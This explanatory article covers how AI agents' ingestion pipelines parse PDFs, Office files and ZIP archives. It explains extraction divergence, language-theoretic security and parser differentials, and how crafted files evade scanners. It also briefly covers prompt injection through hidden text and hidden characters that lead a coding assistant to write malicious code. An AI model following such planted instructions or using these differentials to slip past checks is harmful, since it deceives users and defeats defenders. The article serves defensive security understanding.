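# Hostile documents and parser exploits in the ingestion pipelines of AI agents

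## What happens to a file before the model reads it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to search, open files, run code and send messages. Much of its material arrives as PDFs, Word files, spreadsheets and web pages. Language models take in text, and in many products images, so other software first has to convert each file into one or the other. The ingestion pipeline is all the software that fetches, identifies, unpacks, parses and converts a file before a model receives its content.

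Parsers and extractors do most of the processing before a model reads a file. A parser reads bytes and builds a structured interpretation of them, such as a tree of headings, paragraphs and tables. An extractor is a parser, or a tool built on parsers, that outputs a document's text for a model. Users rarely see that output. They see the human view, which is what an ordinary application such as Word shows in its default view. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, calls a difference between the extracted text and the human view an extraction divergence.

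### From the mailbox to the model's context

Suppose a supplier e-mails a contract as a Word attachment, and the customer has an agent that answers questions about contracts.

The pipeline first fetches the file. If the file is an email attachment, a component pulls the message from the mail server and separates the attachment. The open-source library unstructured can do this separation, but the developer has to switch the option on, according to Unstructured's *Partitioning*. The pipeline handles a linked file in much the same way. LangChain is a framework for building applications on language models, and its *word document* describes a Word loader that downloads the file at a web address to a temporary file, reads it and then cleans up the temporary file.

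Next the pipeline identifies the file's format, which determines the parser it uses. By default, unstructured uses libmagic, a library that inspects the file's content, and falls back on the file extension if libmagic is missing. LlamaIndex, another framework for connecting documents to models, uses the extension, according to its *SimpleDirectoryReader* documentation. The same attachment can therefore reach different parsers in different systems, and the sender chooses the extension. Inspecting the content can also fail. The *Security Model* for Apache Tika, a widely used extraction toolkit, warns that people can craft files to defeat both format detection and text extraction.

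A modern Word file is a ZIP archive, so the pipeline unpacks it next. The archive contains XML parts, which hold text and formatting as nested, labelled elements. One part holds the body, others hold headers, footnotes, comments and styles, and small files record how the parts refer to one another. Attachments can also be plain archives. Apache Tika's *Supported Document Formats* describes how version 1.20 passed each file it unpacked from a ZIP or tar archive to a second parsing stage, so one attachment can set off a parser for every format packed inside it.

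The next step is parsing. LangChain users can parse Word files with docx2txt (a small Word library), unstructured or a Microsoft cloud service, all described in LangChain's *Microsoft Word*. Li points out that the output of any such tool depends on which parts it reads, what it treats as visible, whether it applies display rules such as number formats, and the order in which it writes out content that the page arranges in two dimensions. Word can handle these things differently from the extractor when it draws the page.

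Some pipelines also render the document's pages as images. They may then run optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers text from images, or pass the pages to a model that can read images. Scanned PDFs need this step, which a typical Word contract skips. For PDFs, unstructured's automatic mode normally extracts the text directly if there is any and otherwise uses Tesseract, an OCR program. Cost explains much of the preference for direct extraction. Li estimates that it is roughly two orders of magnitude cheaper than rendering a document and having a vision model read it, and the gap widens with every page.

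The result is plain text or Markdown, a light notation for headings and tables. A chat assistant can put that straight into the model's context, the text the model reads when it answers. A system with thousands of documents has to split and index them first. In *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026), the extractor Docling converted 300 PDFs into Markdown files, one for each PDF, and LlamaIndex loaded them. A splitter then cut them into overlapping passages of 256 to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and dropped any passage shorter than 100 characters. *EpiLens* (2026), a retrieval system for epidemiology papers, splits by paragraph instead.

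*ESOFinder* (2026), which describes a search tool for an observatory's documentation, illustrates the indexing step. The tool splits each document at its headings and gives every passage, along with a summary of the whole document, to a language model, which writes a short description to go with the passage. Another model converts the passage and description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for passages of similar meaning. When a user asks a question, a system of this kind finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and puts them into the context. In a design like ESOFinder's, a model therefore reads the contract once before anybody has asked about it. Any errors the extractor made stay in the index, where, as Li notes, they can affect the answers that other users receive later.

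### Parsers that call other parsers

Most extractors work with others, some handling a single format and others identifying a file and passing it on. Apache Tika (2026) reports that the toolkit covers more than a thousand file types, and LangChain4j's *Class ApacheTikaDocumentParser* describes a framework component that sends Tika a stream of bytes and relies on it to detect the format. In the source code in LlamaIndex's *File*, the Word reader is a thin wrapper around docx2txt, and the PDF reader is a thin wrapper around pypdf. Pozo Ramos, in *Python MarkItDown*, shows how to connect markitdown, a Microsoft converter, to chat programs so that it converts files during a conversation.

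| Extractor | What it reads | Programs it calls | A system that calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pypdf | PDF | none for ordinary text; it parses PDF itself | LlamaIndex |
| pdfminer.six | PDF | none for ordinary text; it parses PDF itself | *EpiLens*, by default |
| Apache Tika | over 1,000 file types | PDFBox for PDF, POI for Office files, Commons Compress for archives, Tesseract for OCR | LangChain4j |
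| Unstructured | e-mail, Office files, PDF, HTML, images | libmagic, pdfminer, Tesseract, LibreOffice, pandoc | LangChain |
| Docling | PDF and Office files | RapidOCR for scanned pages, in one documented set-up | LangChain |
| markitdown | PDF, Office files, HTML, images, audio, web addresses | optional packages for particular formats | chat programs such as Claude Desktop |

An old .doc file can pass through a long chain of programs. LangChain's loader calls the unstructured library, which identifies the file with libmagic, starts LibreOffice, an entire office suite, to convert it to .docx, and parses the result with the function it uses for any .docx file. The developer wrote perhaps two lines of code but now depends on every program in the chain and is exposed to their flaws.

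### What the formats store

A PDF page is a list of instructions for drawing character shapes at given positions in given fonts. The information a program needs to recover the text is separate. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that a font can carry a table mapping character codes to Unicode text, independent of the shapes it draws, and that the PDF standard does not require the two to agree. This separation is useful for search, copying and screen readers, but it also means that drawing a PDF and extracting its text are different computations.

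Office files separate content from display in another way. A spreadsheet may store a cell's number in one XML part and the rule for displaying it in another. A slide records each text box's position but not its place in a reading order. The specification runs to more than 5,000 pages, and Li found that the output of all ten extractors in a test differed somewhere from what a person sees.

HTML, the format of web pages, needs a browser to display the page as its author intended. The browser applies style rules, which can hide or move text, and runs scripts, which can add or remove text. Many extractors do neither. For example, one of LlamaIndex's HTML readers just collects the text inside a chosen tag.

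### Who chooses the parser, and where it runs

When a user uploads a file to a chat assistant, the provider's servers extract its contents. Li observes that vendors do not document this extraction step and can change it without notice. Outsiders have to infer what the parser does from the model's answers. Liu and Ming submitted the same PDFs through vendors' programming interfaces (APIs) and web chats, and the two routes often handled the files differently even when the model name was the same. Running a model locally does not make the parsing visible either. In Ollama and LM Studio, the two desktop programs that Liu and Ming tried, the application parses the PDF before the local model receives any tokens.

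A retrieval system built on LangChain or LlamaIndex is easier to inspect, since its developer picks the loaders and can read their code. Liu and Ming set up seven LangChain PDF loaders, each on a different extraction stack, and the pipeline's security depended on which one they selected, so you learn little about it from the framework's name alone. Retrieval systems also take in documents in bulk, often on a schedule, with no person opening each file.

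Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have no fixed pipeline. The model writes a script, runs it, reads the output and may try something else. Li watched GitHub's Copilot CLI convert documents with pandoc and read spreadsheets with the openpyxl library, while Claude Code and Google's Antigravity unpacked the Office archive and looked through its parts. An agent may process the same file differently on the next run. Looking through the parts helped in Li's tests, because the agent could notice what a standard extractor misses. But the parser runs wherever the agent runs, which for many programmers is the machine that holds their source code and passwords.

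### What a hostile file can do

The attacker controls only the file. Li and Liu and Ming make almost the same assumption, that the attacker cannot touch the model, the developer's standing instructions, the extractor or the user's request. The file arrives by ordinary routes, as an attachment, an invoice, a template from a website or a manuscript for review. This attacker seems weak, but most of the common extractors are open source, so anyone can test a file on them beforehand, and the pipeline will process whatever it gets.

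Both papers cover only files that look normal in an ordinary viewer, and they exclude attacks on the parser itself. Tika's developers have to consider such attacks, and they advise assuming that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parsing process. The files they have in mind may therefore also be malformed in any way the attacker chooses.

A hostile file can do three kinds of harm. First, it can get false text to the model. The extractor omits a clause that people see in the document, or returns one that they don't, and the model answers faithfully from the wrong text. Second, the file can exhaust the service's memory or processor time. This can also happen without an attacker. Apache Tika's developers report that the toolkit occasionally loops forever or allocates surprising amounts of memory, and that anyone who processes enough documents will run into such cases. Third, the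 file can compromise the computer on which the parser runs (the host) by making the parser read or write files or execute the attacker's code with whatever permissions the parser has. The same developers call parsing untrusted data "inherently risky" and point to a talk on language-theoretic security (LangSec), an approach that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language.

False text from an extractor is a different problem from prompt injection, although people often discuss hostile documents as if they posed a single problem. Prompt injection places instructions in content that a model reads, such as an order to forward the user's mail, and it works only if the model follows them. When an extractor delivers false text, the model may do exactly what the user asked and still be wrong. Li's test documents contain no instructions, so a detector of injected instructions has nothing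 to find in them. The two problems can occur together, since text that only the extractor picks up may be an instruction. Liu and Ming treat the model's response to such an instruction as a separate question, which seems right.

Resource exhaustion and host compromise do not depend on the model. Parsers run when the file arrives, so if one hangs during an overnight indexing job, or lets the file execute code, the damage comes before any passage reaches the index. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not help, and neither would a filter that scans extracted text, because it can only run after the parser finishes.

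### How the public record describes parser flaws

Many parser flaws get a CVE, a public identifier made of a year and a number. Apache Tika's *Security* page lists CVE-2025-54988, a flaw in how Tika's PDF parser handled forms written in XML. It affected versions 1.13 to 3.2.1, and later versions fix it. The page also lists CVE-2023-42503, which let a tar archive consume excessive resources. That flaw was in Commons Compress, the archive library Tika calls, and affected Tika versions up to 2.9.0. It has since been fixed.

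The identifier usually comes with a severity score out of 10. The score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs an account or some action by a user, and how much it harms secrecy, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. They describe the flaw in general and give little information about a particular installation. For a desktop program, scorers often assume that a person has to open the file, whereas an ingestion pipeline opens it automatically.

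CVEs also cover the three harms unevenly. Liu and Ming trace their PDF divergences to freedoms in the standard and to tolerated gaps, so there is no bug in any single tool to report. CVEs also miss some cases of resource exhaustion. Under the current security model in Apache Tika's *Security*, denial of service does not count as a security issue when a developer parses files inside the application's own process, and the caller is responsible for containing it. An extractor with no open CVEs can therefore still give a model the wrong contract or crash the service it runs in.

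## What does language-theoretic security say about why parsers fail?

Developers have been fixing parser flaws one CVE at a time for decades, and new ones still turn up in the same few formats. Language-theoretic security (LangSec) attributes this more to the inputs than to programmer carelessness, the usual explanation. Many programs accept inputs that nobody has defined exactly or that are too complicated for a program to check, and in those cases more care does not help much. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) made this argument at length, and *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues) later turned it into a list of mistakes that a code reviewer can look for.

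### Inputs as a formal language

A formal language is a set of strings. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates every string in the set and no others. Sassaman and colleagues start from the idea that any program that reads input has such a language, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A PDF extractor's language is the set of byte sequences that count as valid PDFs.

The program then needs a recogniser, which is code that only decides whether an input belongs to the language. The language determines how powerful the recogniser has to be. Theorists sort languages into classes, following a scheme that Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, and each class corresponds to a machine with a particular kind of memory.

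| Class of language | What a recogniser needs | Example | Can an algorithm always tell whether two descriptions define the same language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | a fixed number of states and no other memory | a date written as eight digits | yes |
| Deterministic context-free | a stack (a pile of notes with only the top one in reach) and one possible move at each step | correctly nested brackets | yes |
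| Context-free in general | a stack, plus the ability to try alternative moves | text that reads the same backwards, with no mark in the middle | no |
| Context-sensitive | working memory in proportion to the input | a length of any size, followed by that much text | no |
| Recursively enumerable | a computer with unlimited memory | computer programs that eventually stop | no |

For languages in the last class, a machine can confirm every valid input but may run forever on an invalid one. Sassaman and colleagues say no recogniser can decide whether every PDF is valid, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript. That holds only if "valid" covers what the scripts will do when they run. Checking that the scripts are well formed is much easier.

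A recogniser that is too weak for its language lets bad input through. In its call for papers, the LangSec (2026) workshop gives the example of developers who check HTML, which has nested elements, with regular expressions, which can only describe regular languages. Much cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a script into somebody else's web page, comes from this mismatch. Sassaman and colleagues found the same mismatch in several security tools that screened database queries with a finite-state model. They found four places in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a common database, where a kind of nesting the model could not follow came up, although the designers of one of the tools had argued that it did not come up in practice.

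The recogniser also has to finish checking the input before the rest of the program starts processing it. LangSec researchers use the slogan "Full recognition before processing" for this rule. An extractor that builds the first pages while still checking the later ones has already acted on bad data by the time it finds the error.

Suppose a program reads a number from a file and uses it as a size without checking it, because the programmer assumed that earlier code had done so. If it hadn't, a bad number can leave the program in a state its designers never planned for, and the rest of the file then determines what the program does. LangSec researchers call these unplanned states and the moves between them a weird machine. An exploit is a program for that machine, which the attacker writes as a file. According to Momot and colleagues, the machine's basic operations are fragments of the victim's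 own code, running on data the programmer never expected.

### Can anyone prove that two parsers agree?

Several parsers often read the same file. A virus scanner may process it first, then an extractor, and a person may open it in Word. A proof that these programs interpret the file the same way would be very useful, and LangSec relies most heavily on theory when addressing this problem.

Equivalence is decidable for deterministic context-free languages, meaning an algorithm can determine whether any two descriptions define the same language, as Géraud Sénizergues proved in a 2001 paper. It is undecidable for context-free grammars in general, so no algorithm can answer correctly for every pair. Momot and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep formats deterministic context-free or simpler. Even for deterministic languages, however, containment (whether one language lies entirely inside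 another) is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every pair of parsers whether the strict one accepts anything the lenient one would refuse.

Undecidability rules out any single method that works for all pairs of grammars, but somebody may still find a proof for a particular pair. Sassaman and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the equivalence of complex parsers "cannot in practice be checked". Momot and colleagues concede that software developers could hardly use Sénizergues's procedure for the decidable case. The procedure also needs a formal description to start from, while most parsers are hand-written code. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can work out which inputs an arbitrary program accepts.

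Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith point out in *Seventy Years of Parsing* that most real formats are finite, because their length fields have a fixed size. In principle, a program could check any such file against a lookup table, and two tables are easy to compare. In practice, the table would be impossible to build because it would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. The theorems about language classes don't apply directly to these formats, but the classes are still a reasonable guide to how hard a format is to reason about.

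The practical advice is still to write one grammar and generate the parsers from it. Momot and colleagues recommend parser generators or libraries such as Hammer, which lets programmers write code that follows the grammar rule by rule. The few people who maintain the tool are then responsible for proving that the generated code is correct.

### A format with two ways to end a message

Parsers can disagree about very simple formats. In an invented format for short replies, a file consists of two digits that give the length of the reply, then the reply itself, then a `#` to mark the end. So `03yes#` contains the reply "yes".

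Two parsers can read the file `11yes#not now#` differently. One programmer's parser reads the two digits, takes that many characters, checks that a `#` comes next, and returns `yes#not now`. Another programmer noticed that the end marker makes the digits unnecessary, and wrote a parser that skips them and returns everything up to the first `#`, which is `yes`. Both parsers work on ordinary files and would pass any test that used only those files. But if the first parser belongs to the program that displays the reply and the second feeds a model, the model receives consent when a person looking at the same file sees a refusal.

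Neither parser has an obvious bug. The format description does not specify whether a reply may contain a `#`, or which parser is right when the length and the marker disagree. A LangSec repair would forbid `#` inside the reply and put a recogniser in front of both parsers. The recogniser would read a two-digit length and then exactly that many characters, reject the file if any of those characters is a `#`, and then require a `#` followed by the end of the file. It would reject the disputed file, and both parsers would return the same text for every file it accepts.

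Both parsers accepted the disputed file, so proving that they accept the same files would not have exposed the problem. The equivalence theorems are about which strings belong to a language, but a pipeline's parsers also need to agree on what those strings contain. Sassaman and colleagues check this with parse tree differential analysis, in which they give two implementations the same input and list the differences between the structures they produce.

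The toy format also shows how poorly length fields fit the formal language classes. A two-digit length allows only finitely many valid files, so the format is regular. If the length could have any number of digits, no context-free grammar would describe the format, and it would break the advice to use only deterministic context-free languages. Yet checking the length is about equally easy in both versions. Length fields are very common in binary formats, and Lucas and colleagues list them among the constructs that the classic scheme does not handle.

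### When browsers and certificate authorities read different names

This kind of disagreement once undermined the system browsers use to distinguish a bank's website from an impostor's. To get a certificate, a site's owner sends a request containing the site's name to a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls the web address and then signs the certificate. Browsers later read the name from that certificate. Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, found that the authority and the browser could read different names in the same data. In one case, the authority's software relied on the stated length of the name, while the browser stopped reading at what it treated as an end marker. In other cases, a request contained several names and different software libraries picked different ones.

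An attacker could therefore prove control of an obscure site and receive a certificate that browsers would accept for a bank, without breaking any encryption. Momot and colleagues count more than 20 such differences in that work. Sassaman (2011) reported in a mailing list post, *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, that the major affected parties had fixed most of the certificate-parsing problems before the researchers presented them in 2009. Sassaman expected people to find more.

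Parser differentials are hard to find because each component may look free of bugs when examined alone, as Ali and Smith observe in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*. At the LangSec (2026) workshop, Applegate and Kellas presented a tool that looks for them in pickle, a Python format often used to save machine learning models. The tool generates pickle files and runs them through Python's three built-in pickle modules. It found 14 discrepancies, four of which could get a malicious file past scanners like those on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Applegate and Kellas reported them all to the Python Software Foundation, though their abstract does not mention any fixes.

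Scanners are a general problem for the same reason. Sassaman and colleagues argue that a monitor in front of a weak program helps only if it interprets the input as the program does, which replaces a recognition problem with an equivalence problem. They say this should not count as a viable solution, which seems too harsh, since a scanner that catches known attacks is still useful. But their argument does apply to an ingestion pipeline in which one library inspects a PDF and a different one extracts its text.

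### Seven mistakes

Momot and colleagues sort input-handling errors into seven kinds and illustrate them with real flaws. Developers have since fixed all the flaws described here.

The best-known cause of parser failure in language-theoretic security is shotgun parsing, in which programmers scatter input checks through the processing code, so the program acts on data it has not fully checked. Nobody can tell which inputs the checks accept as a whole. In the web framework Ruby on Rails, CVE-2016-0752 let a request access files outside the intended folder. No one had specified which file names were acceptable, so that was left to the operating system, which has no information about which of an application's files are meant to be private.

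The next mistake is input-handling code with more computing power than the job requires. The search engine Elasticsearch accepted queries containing scripts in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language, and tried to filter out dangerous scripts. The filter failed, and a query could run code on the server (CVE-2015-1427). Momot and colleagues think a small language made only for queries would almost certainly have prevented this.

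Language-theoretic security (LangSec) treats an input language more complex than deterministic context-free as a fault in the format itself. Adobe Reader handled compressed images that could contain instructions to move the drawing position. It never checked that the position stayed inside the image, so a malicious file could make it write to other parts of memory (CVE-2013-2729). Momot and colleagues argue that the programmer missed this check because the right check depends on everything that came before in the file. This is plausible, but a programming language that checks memory accesses automatically would also have blocked the bad write, so the case is weak evidence for LangSec in particular.

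The fourth mistake is letting programs interpret the same input language differently. Examples include the certificate flaws and a set of Android flaws in which the signature checker and the installer read the same ZIP package differently. The cause is often an incomplete specification, which Momot and colleagues list separately. For example, NSS, the library Firefox uses for certificates, accepted a pattern notation in site names that may never have had a specification, and a hostile certificate could run code on the user's machine (CVE-2009-2404).

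An overloaded field serves two purposes. In 2015 researchers found one in NTP, the protocol that sets computers' clocks. The field identified the key for authenticating a message, but a special value meant that the message needed no authentication. The sender fills in the field, so an attacker could use that value to skip the check.

The last mistake, permissive processing of invalid input, comes from advice by Jon Postel, who wrote many of the internet's early standards. He told programmers to be liberal in what they accept, which helped imperfect programs exchange data but also meant that each program tolerated different errors. Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) is a famous example of permissive processing. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, answered requests that held less data than their stated length, and it filled the gap with whatever was next in the server's memory. Momot and colleagues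 blame the same habit for PDF's popularity among attackers. PDF readers repair damaged files, so an outside checker cannot tell which kinds of damage are hostile and which a reader would quietly fix.

Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that avoiding the seven mistakes would have prevented 35 of them, or about three quarters. They attribute 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. LangSec could not have prevented the remaining 12, which were mostly flaws in cryptography or in the handling of simultaneous operations.

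These are the judgments of LangSec's own advocates about a single library, made in hindsight, when it is easier to see what would have prevented a bug. They are somewhat more credible because Momot and colleagues attributed none of the 47 bugs to an excessively complex input language, the category closest to the theorems. In this sample at least, the simpler advice to check all input first and reject what fails would have prevented most of the bugs.

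### Where the theory runs out

LangSec's principles are easiest to follow in a new format. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a message language for AI agents that stays deterministic context-free even when agents add vocabulary to it, and proves this in the proof checker Lean. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) keeps the contents of entries in a shared record to a regular language. The obvious objection is that nobody can replace PDF or Word, and that someone who receives a contract by e-mail can't choose its format.

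LangSec's approach to old formats is to restrict them to safe subsets. The largest attempt was SafeDocs, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Sergey Bratus, who co-authored both founding papers, created it while he was a programme manager there, from 2018 to 2024 (ACM, 2026). SafeDocs funded tools for building verified parsers for existing formats, and methods for reducing those formats to simple, unambiguous subsets. PDF was a main test case.

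One product of that work is the Arlington PDF Model, published by the PDF Association, an industry body. The PDF standard runs to nearly a thousand pages, and much of it describes the objects a file can contain, which entries each object may have and what type each entry must be. The Arlington model puts these rules into tables that a program can read, so a developer can test a file against the standard automatically, without relying on one programmer's reading of the prose. The tables cover the objects and the relations between them, but not the drawing instructions that put text on the page. Many PDFs in everyday use also break the standard in small ways and open normally, so a pipeline that enforces it strictly will reject files its users want. Repairing those files instead means going back to guessing what their authors meant.

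A more serious objection, for a pipeline that feeds a model, is that recognising a file completely does not settle what it means. A PDF whose font shapes do not match the underlying text codes, like those Liu and Ming studied, is still valid, so a perfect recogniser accepts it. Two programs can correctly parse it into the same structure, and then one draws the shapes while the other outputs the codes. Sassaman and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where programs decode the same message but respond differently, and much extraction divergence is of this kind. A stricter format could ban some of the features involved, but checking whether a font's shapes match its codes requires examining the shapes, which a grammar does not do.

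Parsers also fail because of ordinary coding errors. A programmer can write the recogniser incorrectly, or mishandle valid data after a correct recogniser has accepted it. LangSec's remedy is to generate the recogniser from the grammar and keep it separate from other code, so that reviewers know where to look. Bugs in two web servers support this approach. In 2002, Apache's developers fixed an overflow in the code that reads message lengths. It took more than ten years for anyone to find a very similar bug in Nginx, now also fixed, in a hand-written parser with 57 switch statements that mixed all the parts of the grammar together. However, Brady and Smith told the 2026 workshop that full validation at every function boundary slows programs enough to deter adoption, and they proposed a way to leave out the redundant checks.

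### Is AI security a LangSec problem?

In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono argue that AI security is a problem of language-theoretic security, focusing mostly on model outputs. Applications increasingly ask models for structured outputs, such as a record with named fields, and parse the result. Models also call tools by writing commands. A company that routes requests to language models told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and about 33% involved tool calls. Developers tend to build the parsers for these outputs piecemeal and run them without isolating them from the main application. An attacker who can influence what a model writes may then be able to attack the parser that reads it. They suggest the familiar remedies of strict types, formal checks on each tool call, and sandboxes.

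This part of the argument is sound because a tool call does have a grammar. Their evidence about industry practice is weaker, as they admit, because the survey covers only five start-up founders. They say little about incoming documents, but one of their examples is closely related. Hidden characters in a coding assistant's configuration files can lead the model to write malicious code, while a person reading the same file sees nothing wrong. They classify this as a language-theoretic flaw because the human and the machine interpret the text differently.

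The objection to applying LangSec to language models is that natural language has no recogniser. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) contrasts code injection, where a parser has a clear boundary between instructions and data, with language models, which are designed to blur the two because their flexibility depends on it. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the problem unsolvable. O'Connor, who is sympathetic to LangSec, writes that deciding whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harm requires solving undecidable problems.

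LangSec can't secure a model's reading of a document, because nobody can write down the set of acceptable sentences. "Please send the signed copy to the address below" is a normal line in a contract and might also be an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for. A recogniser can confirm that a document's text field contains well-formed characters and stays within a set length, but it has no rule for telling whether that sentence is an attack. Undecidability is probably not the obstacle, since a model reads and writes a limited amount of text and in principle you can run it and see what it does. LangSec can still help secure the parsers that run before the model and the code that acts on its output.

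## How can two programs find different contents in one archive?

ZIP archives offer good examples of parser differentials, where two parsers interpret the same bytes differently. Modern Office files also use the ZIP format, which dates from 1989. Its specification is loose enough that two competent programmers can write parsers that unpack the same file differently.

### Two descriptions of the same files

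A ZIP archive describes its contents twice. Each packed file has a header in front of it with the file's name, size and compression method. The central directory, which comes after the last file, repeats this information for the whole archive and gives each file's position. A short record at the end of the archive gives the position of the central directory.

If the two descriptions agree, it doesn't matter which one a program uses. Astral, which develops the Python installer uv, explains in a security advisory why programs differ. A program downloading an archive can start at the front and unpack each file as it arrives. A program with the whole archive on disk usually starts at the end, finds the central directory and jumps to the files it wants. Both methods date from when the format had to work on floppy disks, where one archive could span several disks.

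Ordinary editing can also make the two descriptions differ. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, explains in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* that a program can update a packed file by adding a new entry with the same name and leaving the old one in place. It can also delete a file just by removing it from the central directory. The deleted data may remain in the archive, where a parser that starts at the front can still find it.

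| What the archive contains | One parser's result | Another parser's result |
|---|---|---|
| A file with its own header but no entry in the central directory | leaves the file out | extracts the file |
| Two entries with the same name | keeps one copy | keeps the other copy |
| A stated position for the central directory | counts from the start of the archive | counts relative to the record at the end |

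The ZIP specification settles only some of these differences. It forbids files that are missing from the central directory, although parsers that start at the front typically ignore the rule. It does not specify which of two duplicates a program should keep, or how to calculate the position of the directory. Python's built-in ZIP module and uv calculated that position differently, and neither was clearly wrong.

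### What an ambiguous archive could do to an agent

If a pipeline's malware scanner relies on the central directory and the extractor reads from the start of the archive, a sender can include a file that only the extractor finds. Comparing checksums would not reveal this, because both programs receive the same bytes.

Office files have the same problem because the body of a Word document is one of several files packed in an archive. Apache documented a case in POI, the library that Tika uses for Office files. An Office file could contain two entries with the same name, and different programs could read different ones (CVE-2025-31672). A person might see a payment term of 30 days in Word while the extractor returned 90 days from the other copy. POI's developers fixed this in version 5.4.0 of the Office component, which stops with an error if it finds duplicate names.

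The contract example is an inference, and so is any harm to an agent from an ambiguous archive. Li used only valid files, and the studies of ZIP ambiguity tested other software, such as e-mail gateways and package installers. The inference seems fairly safe for retrieval systems, since they use the same kinds of library, but it is weaker for chat assistants, whose extractors are undocumented.

Coding agents are harder to judge. Looking through an Office file's parts helped them in Li's tests, but if an archive contains two copies of a part, the unpacking tool may drop one before the agent sees it. An agent that lists the archive's entries before unpacking it might notice the duplicate.

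### Almost every pair of parsers disagrees about something

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how widespread these disagreements are. It presents *ZipDiff*, a differential fuzzer that alters ZIP files to produce large numbers of odd inputs, gives each one to 50 parsers written in 19 programming languages, and compares what they unpack. Each parser runs in its own container so that it can't affect the others.

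The researchers sorted the disagreements into 14 types of ambiguity, 10 of them new, then built sample files for every type and ran all 50 parsers on them. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers, You and colleagues found that 1,221, or 99.7%, disagreed on at least one type. Reviewers for USENIX Security reproduced the results. According to Larson, the parser with the fewest disagreements was one whose developers chose to reject many doubtful archives, even though it then refuses some that other programs open, which is consistent with LangSec.

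The 99.7% figure means that for almost any two parsers, somebody can build an archive that they unpack differently, and an attacker needs only one such file. It doesn't mean that parsers often disagree about ordinary archives. Astral reviewed the 15,000 most popular packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and found only three with ZIP errors, none of them malicious.

The study also demonstrated attacks in five real-world scenarios. The researchers got files past secure e-mail gateways, spoofed the content of Office documents, impersonated extensions for the code editor VS Code, and altered signed Java packages without failing the signature check in Spring Boot, a Java framework. The fifth scenario targeted plagiarism checkers. Gmail, Coremail and Zoho paid bounties for the reports. The programming language Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot each issued a CVE and have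 fixed the flaws.

The Office scenario comes closest to an ingestion pipeline, and the LibreOffice flaw shows how such a document can have two versions. When the central directory is corrupt, LibreOffice offers a repair mode that rebuilds the document from the headers beside each file. LibreOffice's *CVE-2024-7788* (2024) describes how an attacker could build a signed document for which LibreOffice reported the wrong signature status after the repair. Versions 24.2.5 and 24.8.0 fix this by treating every signature as invalid in repair mode. The repair must still use the headers beside each file, so the recovered text can presumably still differ from what a stricter program would return.

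On Hacker News, the security specialist tptacek praised the paper's research but called most of its practical findings "kind of marginal", since attackers could already evade virus scanners and plagiarism checkers in other ways. The exception was the attack on VS Code extensions. The objection is fair when the attacker wants to deliver malware. It is weaker when a person approves a document and a model then acts on it, because the attacker gains something just by getting the two to read different text.

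Criminals have already used the technique. Tech Monitor reports that the security company Perception Point found attackers joining several ZIP files into one, which archive programs read in different ways. The attackers used this to get malware onto Windows computers without security products detecting it.

Using the same ZIP library everywhere would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. The commenter woodruffw pointed out in the same thread that one library can produce different results when two programs call it with different options.

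### The files that scanners could miss and uv would install

The best-documented case in an everyday programming tool involves uv. Python packages often come as ZIP archives, and uv saves time by unpacking them from the front as they download. Up to version 0.8.5, it did not properly check that the unpacked files matched the central directory, and it calculated the directory's position differently from Python's own ZIP module (CVE-2025-54368).

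An attacker could therefore have published a package that installed harmless files with pip, the standard installer, and malicious ones with uv, or the reverse. Larson notes that uv behaved differently from all the other Python-based ZIP tools, including PyPI's own. A malware scanner built on those tools could have approved a package without examining every file that uv would install.

Astral fixed both problems in version 0.8.6. The installer now compares the two descriptions, refuses the archive if they differ in any way that could matter, and reads to the end to check that no second archive follows. Astral says it is moving towards the "gold standard" of full recognition before parsing, which is almost word for word the LangSec rule.

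Astral rated the flaw as moderate. Its developers and PyPI's maintainers found no sign that anyone had exploited it through PyPI, which now rejects such packages. Companies that get packages from elsewhere have to check their own sources. The commenter cxr thought the alarm about uv was overblown but accepted that an attacker might use such a difference to avoid detection for longer.

The uv case is direct evidence about an installer but only indirect evidence about extractors. It does apply to coding agents that install Python packages, since an agent using an old version of uv would have had the same problem as a person using one. Neither Astral nor Larson mentions anyone trying this against an agent.

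Python's standard ZIP module did not check one of the position records used in very large archives (CVE-2025-8291). The developers fixed this flaw by making the module reject a rare combination of features that no parser can interpret reliably.

### Zombie ZIP

In March 2026, news sites reported a technique called Zombie ZIP that seemed to defeat almost every antivirus product. The ZIP header gives the wrong compression method for the data, so a scanner that follows the header finds what looks like random bytes and raises no alarm. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026) reported that 60 of 63 antivirus products missed the test file six days after the technique became public.

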